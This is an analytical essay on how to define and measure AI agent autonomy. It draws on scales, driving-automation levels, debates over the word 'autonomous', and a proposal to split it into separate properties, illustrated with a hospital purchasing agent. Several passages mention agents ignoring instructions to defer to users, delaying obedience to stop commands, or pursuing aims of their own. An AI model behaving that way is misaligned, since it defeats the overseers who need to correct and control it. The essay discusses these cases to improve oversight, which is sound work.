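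Cihon and colleagues tried to measure autonomy by reading an agent's code without running it, which is cheaper and safer than watching the agent act. Three researchers rated ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for AI agents, as low, middle or high on five attributes. Two concerned impact: the actions the agent could take, and how restricted its environment was. The other three concerned oversight: how the application organised its agents' interactions, whether it kept a human in the loop, and how well people could observe it. Some ratings came from simple settings, such as AutoGen's setting for human input, which developers can set to "always", "terminate" or "never". Seven of the ten applications got the highest autonomy rating for human involvement, meaning their agents never consult the user.

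The raters agreed fairly well overall, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.64 (0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement). They agreed most on how the agents interacted (0.67) and on human involvement (0.65), and least on what actions the agents could take (0.30), partly because developers can add their own tools. Ten applications is a small sample, but the results favour a narrow scale like that of Feng and colleagues, which leaves out the attribute the raters agreed on least.

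Reading code reveals design and some permissions, but not behaviour. It can show that the hospital's software asks for approval for orders above 5,000 euros, but not whether the person who clicks "approve" reads the order. Cihon and colleagues also found that human involvement is hard to rank. They ask whether an agent that needs approval after every mouse click is more or less autonomous than one that needs approval only after trying several search tools, and suggest that the answer may depend on which actions need approval.

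Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers behaviour in real use and some of the permissions users grant. It measures how long Claude Code, the company's coding agent, worked before it finished, asked a question, or was stopped by its user. The median was about 45 seconds. At the 99.9th percentile, the time nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45. The increase was smooth across model releases, which suggests that better models were not the only cause. Anthropic acknowledges that time is an imperfect measure of autonomy, because a faster model can do the same work in less time.

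The most useful finding for anyone designing a scale is that experienced users' agents were more autonomous than new users' when judged by approvals, but less autonomous when judged by interruptions. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with over 40 per cent for people with around 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted it in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for new users.

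Anthropic also had Claude rate the risk and autonomy of 998,481 individual actions by agents, each on a scale from 1 to 10. Retrieving patients' medical records averaged 4.4 for risk and 3.2 for autonomy, while sending meeting reminders averaged 1.7 for risk and 7.6 for autonomy. These scores allow only rough comparisons because Claude used its general judgement instead of fixed criteria, but they suggest that a regulator should not substitute an autonomy score for a risk score. *Recursive Governance* avoids this mistake by scoring potential harm separately on a scale from 1 to 10, then combining that score with the autonomy score and the complexity of the agent's tools.

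Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment*, propose a formula based on an agent's tasks. They distinguish autonomy from delegated authority, and try to measure how independently an agent behaves in practice. Their initiative rate (IR) is the share of tasks that the agent creates for itself, and their consultation rate (CR) is the share that require it to consult someone. The autonomy score is a weighted combination of the two:

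Autonomy score = w₁ × IR + w₂ × (1 − CR), where the weights w₁ and w₂ add up to 1.

Suppose the hospital weights both parts equally and counts its 20 checks as consultations, so CR is 0.05. If the agent decides for itself what the hospital needs, IR is 1 and the score is 0.975. If ward staff request every order, IR is 0 and the score is 0.475, although staff leave 380 orders unchecked in both cases. Two agents can also get the same score when someone responsible for oversight would want to tell them apart. An agent that creates all of its tasks and consults someone on half of them scores 0.75, and so does one that creates half of its tasks and never consults anyone.

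Trumpler and colleagues tested their formula in 240 runs of a simulated beer supply chain. In each run, they told the AI agent at one of four companies to act at one of five levels of autonomy, modelled on those of Feng and colleagues. At the lowest level, they told the agent that the user should be in charge at all times. A simple program played the user and approved every request.

The scores ranged from 0.33 to 0.97, but their mean was 0.83 and very few were low, even though a fifth of the runs used the lowest-level instructions. Telling a model to defer to its user may not reliably make it do so. The formula may also have raised the scores, because each agent started with only three broad goals and had to create more specific tasks for itself. Either way, a developer who wrote "Level 1" in an agent's instructions would still need to check how it behaved. More autonomy also did not always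 produce better results. Higher scores were associated with lower costs for the distributor and higher costs for the retailer, and had no statistically significant relationship with costs at the other two companies.

### Is autonomy really a matter of degree?

Osmond and Jego reject scales altogether because they consider chatbots and agents different in kind. Regulators commit what they call the "levels of autonomy" fallacy when they place both on the same spectrum and distinguish them only by how much a human is involved. Removing people does not turn a chatbot into an agent, because a developer still has to put the model inside a program that reads its text as a command, carries out the command, gives the model the result, and repeats the cycle until some condition is met.

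Osmond and Jego are right about the difference between a chatbot and an agent, and a scale that ignored it would be misleading. But a regulator could use a yes-or-no test to decide which systems are agents, and then use a scale to compare them. This is compatible with Osmond and Jego's own account of autonomy as the absence of a human confirmation step between the model's output and the action that follows. A developer can require confirmation for every action, some or none. The hospital's agent would run in the same kind of loop whether staff confirmed 400 orders a month, 20 or none, but the patient's safety could depend on how many they confirmed.

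Osmond and Jego's worry about thresholds is harder to answer. They warn that regulators who define agentic AI as starting at Level 4 create a safe harbour for Level 3 systems that can already plan and carry out several steps with tools. Any scale with legal consequences has this problem, since companies will have a reason to design products that fall just below the line. On Feng and colleagues' scale, a company might turn a Level 5 agent into a Level 4 one by adding an approval button that everyone clicks without reading. Feng and colleagues list such "rubber stamping" as an open problem.

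### What the levels for cars actually measure

Supporters of scales often cite driving as a precedent. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (J3016, 2021) sets out six levels, from no driving automation (0) to full driving automation (5), though it avoids the word "autonomous". The levels specify which parts of driving the person handles and which the system handles. At Level 3, for example, the system drives under certain conditions, but a person must be ready to take over when the system alerts them. At Level 4, the system can bring the car to a safe state by itself.

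According to SAE International, manufacturers assign these levels to express how they intend a feature to work, not to report a measurement, and no complete set of tests could conclusively verify a level. So the person in charge of a Level 3 car is still responsible for taking over, even if they have fallen asleep. Similarly, a Level 4 feature does not drop to Level 2 when a test driver supervises it on the road.

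This is a serious problem for autonomy certificates, which are supposed to guarantee that an agent will behave at a certain level "and no higher". An issuer can test only some of the situations the agent will meet. If nobody can write a complete test for a car on a road, a complete test for an agent that can browse the web seems even less likely. Certifying particular controls would be more realistic. An inspector can check that the hospital's ordering system refuses to send an order above 5,000 euros until a named person approves it, whatever the model does.

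SAE International also says that its levels are "nominal, rather than ordinal", meaning that the numbers are names and not a ranking. It explains that Level 4 is not necessarily better or more sophisticated than Level 3, or later to reach the market. But the system does take over more of the driving as the numbers rise, and a scale of autonomy needs only that kind of order. The mixed results from the simulated supply chain are another reason not to treat a higher level as an improvement.

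SAE International's ban on fractional levels matters more. No one may call a feature "Level 2.5", because that would blur who is responsible for which part of the driving. SAE also assigns levels to features rather than whole cars, so one car can have a Level 2 highway feature and a Level 4 parking feature. Under the same rules, the hospital would treat its agent's orders above 5,000 euros as one function, at Level 4, and smaller orders as another, perhaps at Level 5, instead of averaging them into a "Level 4.5". This would make the agent somewhat easier to place on the scale, but the hospital could no longer describe the agent's autonomy with one number.

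A level that a manufacturer or hospital assigns can still be useful as a commitment. Suppose the hospital declared that a person would approve every substitution but left nobody on duty at night. Under SAE International's approach, the declared level would stay the same. An inspector could compare the declaration with the night's staffing and approval records and find that the hospital had broken its commitment.

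## Stop calling machines autonomous

SAE International's J3016, the source of the driving levels that supporters of scales often cite, avoids the word "autonomous". The 2021 edition lists it among "deprecated terms", which SAE avoids because they are imprecise or because people often apply them to cars whose drivers still have to do part of the driving. George Nicols, a Toyota engineer who has worked on the standard since 2017, told Mobility Engineering in 2022 that SAE had rejected the word from the start. The first edition came out in 2014, so the car industry has had more than ten years to get used to the change.

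### Why SAE dropped the word

SAE first objects that the meaning of "autonomous" has drifted. Researchers in robotics and AI used the word for systems with "the ability and authority to make decisions independently and self-sufficiently". Others then broadened it to cover everything such a system does, so that it meant much the same as "automated". Some people now reserve it for Level 5 cars, which can drive anywhere a person could. Others use it for every level, and some US state laws apply it from roughly Level 3 upwards. Calling a car autonomous therefore doesn't settle whether its driver may look away from the road.

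Calling a system autonomous also obscures what it depends on. A car that needs outside data for important functions is not self-sufficient, and SAE would call it "cooperative" rather than autonomous. This objection applies well to AI agents. The hospital's purchasing agent might run on another company's servers and rely on a supplier's catalogue. If the catalogue wrongly listed two products as equivalent, the agent could order the wrong one without making a mistake itself. An investigator who thought of the agent as autonomous might take longer to check the catalogue.

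SAE's remaining reason comes from law, where autonomy means self-government. SAE says even the most advanced driving systems do not govern themselves, because they run on algorithms and obey their users' commands. This argument is less convincing for AI agents. All software runs on algorithms, and an agent's owner has to test whether it obeys. In the simulated beer supply chain, telling an agent to leave its user in charge did not reliably produce low autonomy scores.

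SAE rejects several related terms too.

| Term | SAE's objection | SAE's alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Self-driving | It can mean that no driver is present, that no user is doing the driving, or that the system is doing any part of it | Driving automation |
| Unmanned | It covers both a car with a remote driver and a car that the system operates | Driving automation |
| Robotic | It could describe any automation technology | Driving automation |
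| Automated vehicle, autonomous vehicle | One car can have several features at different levels, and some cars allow a human driver while others do not | "Level 2 driving automation system-equipped vehicle", or "Level 4 ADS-equipped vehicle" (ADS stands for automated driving system) |
| Control, without further explanation | It has different meanings in engineering, law and everyday speech | "Operate", or "perform the dynamic driving task", which includes steering, braking and watching the road but not choosing the destination |

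SAE's objection to "automated vehicle" may be its most useful one outside driving. It wants people to describe the activity as automated, not the machine. A hospital following this advice would say that it had automated its orders of up to 5,000 euros, not that it had an autonomous purchasing agent. An inspector would know from the first description which orders to look at. SAE also distinguishes a car that is equipped with a system from one that the system is operating at the time, which would help establish what was switched on when an accident happened.

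SAE worries that saying "the driver does not have control" could wrongly suggest that people have lost all authority over the car. It permits the word "control" if writers explain what they mean by it, including which goals and processes a human designer has fixed and what authority people or computers have over the rest. Meaningful human control, the standard proposed for self-driving cars, partly meets this requirement because it has two conditions.

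### Does the word shift responsibility away from people?

Helen Smith, Kerstin Eder and Jonathan Ives object to "autonomous" on moral grounds. TAS Functionality Node's *Hasta la vista baby*, from their research group at the University of Bristol, summarises the argument. The T-800, the robot in the *Terminator* films, adapts to its surroundings and makes decisions, but Smith, Eder and Ives say it is not autonomous because somebody else sets its overall goals and limits. They argue that calling a system autonomous treats it as a moral agent that can be held responsible for bad decisions, even though nobody can fine a computer or send it to prison. They want language that keeps responsibility with the people who design, develop and operate the system.

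The claim about the T-800 is too hasty. The hospital also sets the goals and limits of its human purchasing clerks, and they are still autonomous people. Unlike the T-800, they can object to the goal, resign, and answer for what they did. The concern about responsibility could still be right, because it depends on how people react to the word "autonomous", which experiments could test. Smith, Eder and Ives have a strong case if the patient's family would be less likely to blame a supplier that told them "the autonomous agent selected the product" than one that said "our software selected the product".

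In *Reframing AI Discourse*, Johnson and Verdicchio (2017) make a related argument that relies less on moral agency. They say AI researchers use "autonomy" as a metaphor for several kinds of computation, while the public takes it to mean something close to free will. They also describe a "sociotechnical blindness", in which people talk about an AI system as if nobody had made the decisions that produced it. They propose distinguishing the program or robot, which they call a computational artefact, from the AI system, which also includes the people and institutions around it.

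By their definition, the hospital's AI system includes whoever set the 5,000-euro limit, whoever decided that staff would check only 20 orders a month, and whoever let the agent choose unapproved products. Saying "the agent bought the wrong product" leaves these people out.

Johnson and Verdicchio apply the same idea to a well-known example of a responsibility gap, a case in which an AI system causes harm and nobody seems properly responsible. The philosopher Andreas Matthias imagined a robot dog that learns to gallop because galloping saves battery power, and then runs into a child. Matthias thought nobody could fairly be blamed for something so unforeseeable. Johnson and Verdicchio reply that the designers who gave the dog the ability to gallop and a goal of saving power should also have programmed it to avoid obstacles. This reply works for the dog because a collision is an obvious danger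 for anything that runs around a flat, but it works less well when the harm is harder to anticipate.

Some of their reassurance is also outdated. They argue that a machine can act only if its software contains a command for the action, and mention a Microsoft chatbot that learned racial slurs from Twitter users but did not learn to use internet banking. An agent that can operate a web browser could open a banking site even if nobody wrote a banking command. The hospital's agent likewise needed no written instruction to swap one product for another. But someone gave it access to the ordering system, so the argument about hidden human choices still holds.

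Johnson and Verdicchio do not want to abolish the word "autonomous". They compare two programs that buy shares in the best available company. When two companies tie, one program asks its user to choose, while the other picks by a rule such as alphabetical order. They call the second program more autonomous. A program that prints the first hundred prime numbers needs no help either, but it would be odd to call it autonomous, because the programmer fixed every step in advance. They conclude that an artefact is autonomous when conditions in its environment determine its course of action while it runs, without human intervention. Anyone who bans the word needs another way to distinguish such artefacts from programs whose every step is fixed in advance.

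### Do machines fail the test for personal autonomy?

*Personal Autonomy and Autonomous Systems* (Battaglia, 2026) uses John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility to explain what machines lack. On this theory, a person is responsible for an action only if they have "guidance control" over it. The process that produced the action must respond reasonably well to reasons, and it must be the person's own, meaning that they have taken responsibility for it. Battaglia adds that responsibility depends on relationships in which people make demands of one another, ask for reasons and accept blame. In Battaglia's view, machines cannot take part in these relationships, however independently they work.

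The ownership condition is harder for a machine to meet. Suppose a nurse tells the purchasing agent that a patient is allergic to latex, and it orders different gloves. At least on the surface, it has responded to a reason. If the nurse later asked about the harmful substitution, the agent could also produce an explanation and an apology. But it would have nothing at stake in the exchange, and the hospital would still have to compensate the patient. Battaglia would say the agent had produced the words without making the commitment that normally goes with them.

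The University of Cape Town's *Self-Driving Cars & Care Bots* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by a simpler route:

1. Autonomy requires self-legislation, moral responsibility and genuine free will.
2. Humans have these qualities.
3. Robots and AI lack them, because programming and outside inputs determine what they do.
4. So people should describe robots and AI as "independently functional", not autonomous.

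These two arguments conflict. Fischer and Ravizza are compatibilists, who hold that people can be responsible for their actions even if earlier causes determined them. On their view, being determined does not by itself rule out autonomy, so the third step needs a better reason. Battaglia offers one by pointing to ownership and accountability.

Both arguments also need the premise that people who hear a machine called autonomous tend to take the word in its human sense. Without it, the arguments show at most that machines lack the kind of autonomy people have, which is not enough to show that people should stop using the word. Words often have several meanings, and a computer "virus" does not have to be alive. Battaglia also uses the word, referring to the "operational autonomy" of artificial systems.

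### Which word should replace it?

"Automated", the obvious replacement, isn't much clearer. Lee Aho, a manager at the car-parts supplier Hitachi Astemo, told Mobility Engineering that an ordinary person told a car was automated might expect to get in and do nothing. Two managers at another supplier, Magna, used "automated" for systems that keep the driver involved. SAE uses "automated driving system" only for Levels 3 to 5, where the system does all of the driving while it is engaged. So a Level 2 car is automated as the Magna managers use the word, but it does not have an automated driving system by SAE's definition.

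Aho also said that nobody could take a nap in the back of a Level 4 car, because it might hand control back. Under J3016, a car that relies on a person to take over is Level 3. If a manager who works on these systems can mix up the levels, careful terminology alone will not make ordinary drivers understand them.

"Independent", the University of Cape Town's choice, has less moral weight than "autonomous" and is close to what engineers usually mean. But SAE's point about hidden dependence applies to it even more directly, since an agent that relies on a supplier's catalogue is not independent of the supplier. A hospital might also use the word to avoid blame, because it suggests an independent contractor, who usually answers for their own negligence, while the client often does not.

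"Unsupervised" is more precise about the 380 monthly orders that nobody checks, although it leaves out the agent's freedom to choose products. A regulator could also describe the specific system instead of looking for a single substitute term. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood et al., 2026) recommends this approach for the term "AI", using military technology as its main example. It calls for researchers, developers and policymakers to say exactly which systems they mean and what benefits and risks those systems have. For the hospital, a regulator might write "software that places orders of up to 5,000 euros without approval and may choose substitutes". This description is longer, but it would be much more useful to the patient's lawyer than any of the adjectives.

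### Evidence that names mislead people

The best evidence comes from driver-assistance systems. In 2019 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research organisation funded by insurers, asked drivers about five systems that all required the driver to pay attention, giving the systems' names but not their manufacturers. About 48 per cent of those asked about "Autopilot" thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33 per cent or fewer for each of the other names. Some respondents had probably heard of Autopilot in the news, so its reputation may explain part of the gap.

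A later experiment for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety called the same system "AutonoDrive" for some drivers and "DriveAssist" for others. The AutonoDrive group expected more from it. However, the researchers had also emphasised the system's abilities to that group and its limitations to the other, so the name was not the only difference.

In November 2023, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) accused Tesla of misleading buyers by advertising its driver-assistance features as "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" and claiming that the system was designed for trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". After a five-day hearing in 2025, an administrative law judge agreed and proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. The DMV adopted the judge's findings but reduced the penalty, giving Tesla 60 days to deal with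 the name "Autopilot" (California DMV, *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025).

The judge described the name "Autopilot" as deliberately ambiguous, but "Full Self-Driving" as "actually, unambiguously false and counterfactual", according to Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse 'Full Self-Driving' false advertising ruling*. Tesla had already changed the second name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". It then stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and so avoided a suspension, as the California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) confirmed.

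Tesla has asked a court to reverse the ruling. It argues that the DMV called no consumers as witnesses and relied almost entirely on one law professor, according to KFI AM 640's *Tesla Sues California DMV Over Self-Driving Ad Dispute* (2026). It also says that nobody could buy or use the features without repeatedly being told that they did not make the car autonomous. These objections are reasonable, but Tesla's own evidence weakens them. Electrek reports that, in a poll by Tesla's expert, the systems' names left roughly a third of buyers at least partly confused about what the systems could do.

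Customers have had less success in a separate federal case. In October 2026 an appeals court ruled that they could not sue as a class because there was no proof that they had all seen the same statement about the cars' hardware on Tesla's website, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes*. Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class* reports that the drivers have since asked the full court to take up the question. The October ruling did not decide whether the name misled customers.

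Tesla also changed the name in Europe that month. *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Germany's transport ministry had called the name misleading, because the driver must pay attention at all times and remains fully responsible. The product is now "Tesla Assisted Driving". Tesla changed little else on its German page. It still promises that the car will drive "almost anywhere" under supervision, and the page ends with a section titled "The future is autonomous". In the same talks, Tesla and the ministry agreed on a speed cap, which probably matters more to pedestrians than the new name. The system can exceed the speed limit by up to 10 per cent, whereas the version approved in the Netherlands reportedly allows up to 50 per cent.

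The evidence from cars supports strict rules on product names, but it is much less relevant to the word "autonomous" in laws on AI agents. Drivers see a brand name and decide within seconds whether to watch the road, while a hospital buying a purchasing agent has a contract, technical documents and time to run tests. Most of the disputed names also didn't use the word "autonomous", and "Full Self-Driving" was misleading because the car could not fully drive itself. Smith, Eder and Ives worry that people may blame a system's makers too little, and studies of whether people trust a system too much, such as a survey about hands on steering wheels, don't measure that.

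### Objections to dropping the word

More than a decade after SAE's decision, most people outside engineering still say "autonomous". Mobility Engineering published its interviews with Nicols and others in a magazine called *Autonomous Vehicle Engineering*. The interviews followed a dispute over a *New York Times* article that called a Level 2 system "self-driving". According to Ed Niedermeyer, a former communications director of an industry coalition that educates the public about the technology, the *Times* editors defended the article by saying that Americans do not understand the difference between driver assistance and autonomous driving. Even the Bristol TAS group, which published Smith, Eder and Ives's argument, has "Autonomous Systems" in its name.

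Legislators mostly kept the word too, although the UK chose "automated" for the title of its Automated Vehicles Act. The California case shows why they might want to keep it. The DMV complained that Tesla's cars could not operate as "autonomous vehicles", and Tesla replied that it had told buyers the features did not make a car "autonomous". Both sides needed a word for a car that drives without supervision, and both used "autonomous". The case is good evidence against calling a supervised car self-driving, but it also shows that "autonomous" can work well as a legal category when a regulator defines it for one kind of machine.

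Another objection is that "automated" makes some systems sound more predictable than they are. *The age of machine autonomy* (Bächle, 2023) distinguishes automatic systems from autonomous ones, which can adapt to situations that nobody planned for step by step. A manager who bought "automated purchasing" might expect software that reorders whatever is on a list, and would then have no reason to ask what the agent does when a product is out of stock, which is the question that mattered to the patient. SAE can avoid this problem because it also states what the driver and the system each have to do. A regulator that replaced "autonomous" with "automated" without adding a similar statement could make oversight worse.

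Supporters of the word also point out that it can have a technical meaning without implying moral agency. The German research institute HIIG notes that engineers and computer scientists have considerably narrowed the meaning of "autonomous systems", and that the familiar label helps them talk to the public and to other disciplines. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and 'Autonomy'*, Seixas-Nunes (2022) defines autonomy as an artificial system's capacity to carry out tasks without human supervision, and argues that autonomous weapons are still weapons and not legal agents. Legislators can write this distinction into law in a single clause, as California partly did in AB 316, and the clause applies whatever companies call the machine.

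This answer works well in court, where a judge has to follow the definition, but it helps less on a hospital ward. A nurse who hears that the purchasing agent is autonomous may reasonably assume that somebody has decided it no longer needs watching. The hospital could correct that assumption without settling the argument over the word, by having the ordering screen show which of the night's orders nobody has checked.

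## Split autonomy into several concepts

Supporters of splitting would give a separate concept to each question people have in mind when they call an agent autonomous, and would write rules with those concepts instead of "autonomy". One such question is whether anyone has checked the agent's orders. A screen that shows unchecked orders would answer it, but a nurse could not learn from that screen whether the agent had permission to swap products, or whether anyone on the night shift could have stopped it.

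Philosophers who redesign a concept usually look for a single successor, as the astronomers did with "planet". *Re-engineering knowledge* (Nado, 2021) defends replacing a faulty concept with several successors, and tries this out on the concept of knowledge. This suits concepts with several jobs, because a change that improves a concept for one job can spoil it for another. The hospital's head of purchasing and the patient's lawyer, for example, need the word for different jobs, and a definition that mixed their concerns might serve neither. The formula that Trumpler and colleagues tested has this problem, since it can give two very different agents the same score.

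### What is left when nobody may say "autonomous"

Some arguments about autonomy are only about the word. In *Verbal Disputes*, Chalmers illustrates this with an example from the philosopher William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them. People who agree about every movement can still argue over whether the man goes round the squirrel. He does if "going round" means passing to its north, east, south and west, but not if it means passing its front, sides and back.

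Chalmers proposes a method for testing whether an argument is only about a word. The people arguing stop using the word and look for a sentence that they still disagree about and that was part of the original argument. If they find one, they were arguing at least partly about the world. If they can't, they were probably arguing only about the word. The method can fail for very basic words, because banning one may leave people with no way to state a real disagreement.

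Imagine that a hospital manager says the purchasing agent was autonomous, because nobody at the hospital touched the order. The patient's lawyer says it wasn't, because it was doing a job that the hospital had given it. Neither denies the other's facts. Once they stop using "autonomous", and close relatives such as "self-governing", they have nothing left to disagree about on those two points. But they may find that they disagree about other things:

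- Did the hospital's rules allow the agent to order a product that was not on the approved list?
- Did the ward's request name a particular product, or leave the agent to choose one?
- Could anyone have cancelled the order before the product reached the patient?
- Could the agent have worked out that the substitute was unsuitable?
- Should somebody have looked at the order before it went out?
- Should the hospital compensate the patient?

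People could use records, settings and tests to answer the questions about rules, requests, cancellation and ability. The other questions, whether somebody should have looked and whether the hospital should pay, concern people's duties. Better vocabulary will not settle them, but it can stop people from unintentionally answering them when they call a system autonomous.

The manager might argue that the agent was autonomous, that autonomous agents answer for their own decisions, and that the hospital therefore owes nothing. The first premise is plausible only if "autonomous" means "unsupervised", as the agent was when it placed the order, while the second is plausible only if it means "self-governing", as adults who answer for their actions are. The conclusion doesn't follow, because the premises use the word in different senses. Carnap removed a similar error from the theory of confirmation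 by separating two meanings of "confirms", and the manager's argument is a good reason to think that the meanings of "autonomy" need to be separated too.

Someone who accepts all this might still ask whether the agent was *really* autonomous. Chalmers would number the meanings. If "autonomous₁" means unsupervised and "autonomous₂" means choosing one's own purpose, the agent was autonomous₁ that night but not autonomous₂. Anyone who knows this, and knows why each property matters, learns nothing more about the agent by finding out which property should be called simply "autonomous". Chalmers expects most philosophical terms to be like this, with several useful concepts close to each term and no single concept that fits it best.

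Chalmers makes an exception for laws and contracts, where the meaning of a word can decide a case. If a statute required a supervisor for every "autonomous system", the manager and the lawyer would have to argue over the word, and a judge would have to choose a meaning. Legislators therefore have a reason to apply the method before any dispute arises. They could instead require a person to approve any order for a product outside the approved list, and a court could then use the ordering records to check whether that happened.

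### Ways to divide autonomy

Engineers have proposed splitting the concept for practical reasons. A task force of the US Defense Science Board advised the military to stop debating definitions of levels of autonomy, which its members found irrelevant to the real problems. Soon afterward, in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (2013), Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues agreed and argued that autonomy has at least two dimensions: self-sufficiency, a machine's ability to take care of itself, and self-directedness, its freedom from outside control. NASA's early Mars rovers were more self-sufficient than self-directed. Because a failure would have been so expensive, NASA let them do less alone than they could and had a large team of engineers manage them closely.

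This distinction separates two opposite mistakes. People under-rely on a machine when they stop it from doing something it does well, and over-trust it when they leave it free to do something it does badly. If the hospital's agent could not judge whether two products were equivalent, letting it swap them unchecked was over-trust. The hospital could respond by giving the agent better product data or by taking the decision away from it. Someone who saw only a single autonomy score would not know there were two remedies. Bradshaw and colleagues also use the distinction to argue against scales of autonomy. A machine can be low on self-sufficiency and high on self-directedness, so it may have no clear place on a single scale.

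Two dimensions are still too few for the hospital. Self-directedness covers how often people check the agent, what it may do without asking, and how much choice its instructions allow. The hospital could change each of these separately.

Feng and colleagues separate autonomy from agency, which they define as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. Their scale of user roles measures only autonomy. An agent that can use only a calculator has little agency, but it has a lot of autonomy if it runs unsupervised in the background all day. An agent that has many tools but keeps asking its user for feedback has more agency and less autonomy. The researchers describe the two properties as separate means of governing agents. A regulator could restrict an agent's tools or require it to consult people more often.

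The example is convincing, but "agency" is an awkward name for what an agent loses when someone removes a tool. Philosophers connect agency with acting for reasons, and often moral responsibility. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that some people deny machines can form real intentions, and say they use the term broadly. A legislator who replaced "autonomy" with "autonomy and agency" would be using two words with human associations instead of one.

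Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), who work for the oil company ExxonMobil, rate what an AI agent can do on one scale, from C1 to C5, and what the company allows it to do on another. Their paper, *Separating Capability from Permission*, compares agents to employees, who may be able to do a task alone and still need approval for it.

| Permission | What people do | What the system does |
|---|---|---|
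| A1 | Start each task themselves | Carries out one limited task at a time |
| A2 | Make the decisions and act on them | Gives advice only |
| A3 | Supervise | Acts, subject to approval, a way to undo its actions, or another safeguard |
| A4 | Set goals and limits in advance | Works towards the goal without supervision of each step |
| A5 | Set policies | Makes and carries out decisions within those policies |

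Reviewers assess capability first because it limits permission, so a C4 system cannot go above A4. They then consider how much harm the system could do, whether anyone could reverse its actions, and who would be accountable. If the risk is too high, they choose a lower permission level. If it is too high even at A1, the company should redesign the system.

Two ExxonMobil systems illustrate the method. One finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. Zheng and colleagues rate its capability C4, but the company runs it at A3 because a badly chosen repair could corrupt other data. The other helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. Its capability is rated C3, but the company lets it only give advice (A2), partly because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment after it has gone down a well. In both cases, a single autonomy level would hide the gap between capability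 and permission. Separate scales also let the company raise or lower a system's permission later without reassessing its capability.

Zheng and colleagues say these cases show that the framework manages risk effectively. But the cases describe how the company chose the levels, not whether it had fewer accidents afterwards. Their rule that capability limits permission would also stop the company from letting a program that can only do sums run unsupervised, because the program is at C1, even though the calculator agent that Feng and colleagues describe seems harmless. Zheng and colleagues take the better view elsewhere, when they say that a less capable system may have greater freedom within a tightly limited task.

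Kasirzadeh and Gabriel keep autonomy as a single property but add three others. Efficacy is how much an agent can affect its environment, weighted by how much that environment matters to people. Goal complexity concerns how many subgoals an agent can balance and put in order, and generality is how many kinds of task it can handle. An agent's profile is its grade from 0 to 5 on each of the four properties.

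AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, gets a grade of 3 for autonomy, the same as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 language model, with tools such as a web browser. But AlphaGo gets 1 for efficacy, because it can affect only the game, while Claude gets 3. AlphaGo also gets lower grades for goal complexity (2, against Claude's 4) and generality (1, against 3). A regulator whose rule used only the autonomy grade would have to treat the two systems alike.

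The top grade for goal complexity is for agents that can both generate their own goals and interpret vague ones, two abilities that the hospital needs to keep apart. The purchasing agent interprets a vague goal whenever a ward asks for "the usual gloves", but it did not choose its own purpose. Yamada (2025), in *Constitutive Components for Human-Like Autonomous Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes weak autonomy, which means acting under goals set by others, from strong autonomy, which means acting under one's own goals and values. Yamada places the two on one continuous spectrum, as the words "weak" and "strong" suggest. "Goal latitude" and "self-legislation" would suit the hospital better, because an agent with a great deal of latitude may have no purposes of its own.

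### Testing the hospital's agent on six properties

None of these splits covers everything the manager and the lawyer still disagreed about. The six properties in the hospital example come closer, and people could look for evidence about each one separately.

| Property | Value for the purchasing agent | Evidence that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Operational independence | High: nobody checks 95 per cent of orders | Time-stamped records of who opened each order, and whether they did so before it went out |
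| Delegated authority | Up to 5,000 euros per order, but unclear for products outside the approved list | The hospital's written policy and the permission settings in the ordering system |
| Goal latitude | Enough to choose a different product | The agent's instructions, and a comparison of what wards requested with what it ordered |
| Responsiveness to correction | Unknown | Unannounced tests, some of them at night, that count the orders still going out after a command to stop |
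| Capability | Can find and order substitutes, but may not be able to judge whether they are safe | Trials in a copy of the ordering system with some products out of stock |
| Self-legislation | No sign of any | Records of orders that served no purpose the hospital had set |

Self-legislation would be the hardest to establish, because an order that serves no purpose might be a mistake. The other gaps are easier to fill. If the hospital had completed this table before switching the agent on, staff would have noticed that no one had decided whether the agent could order unapproved products. A report that the agent was "highly autonomous" would not have prompted that question.

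Each value applies only to a particular task and setting. Bradshaw and colleagues give the example of a thermostat, which seems self-sufficient in a house but would be inadequate outdoors in Antarctica. Similarly, the purchasing agent might be good at choosing printer paper but bad at choosing surgical gloves.

The hospital could change most of these properties one at a time. More checking would lower only the agent's operational independence. If wards requested products by catalogue number instead of by description, the agent would have less goal latitude, even with nobody on duty. A policy against buying anything outside the approved list would reduce its authority but not its abilities. A better model might recognise unsuitable substitutes, which would make the agent more capable without giving it new permissions. If an update made the agent finish its current batch of orders before obeying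 a stop command, only its responsiveness to correction would change.

Self-legislation could also vary separately, although no setting controls it. An agent might conclude that the hospital was wasteful and try to order less than the wards needed, even if staff had to approve every order and the spending limit was 50 euros. It would then have an aim of its own but hardly any freedom to pursue it.

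Some changes affect two properties at once. If the hospital enforced the approved list by removing all other products from the ordering system, the agent would lose both the permission and the ability to buy them. An inspector would still want to record permission and ability separately, because a written ban and a technical block can fail in different ways.

### Would a longer list work in practice?

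A critic could reply that the properties usually rise together, even if they can vary separately. People give more freedom to systems that do their jobs well, so a score for one property might be a good enough guide to the others. Bradshaw and colleagues even describe the designer's main challenge as increasing self-sufficiency and self-directedness while keeping them in balance.

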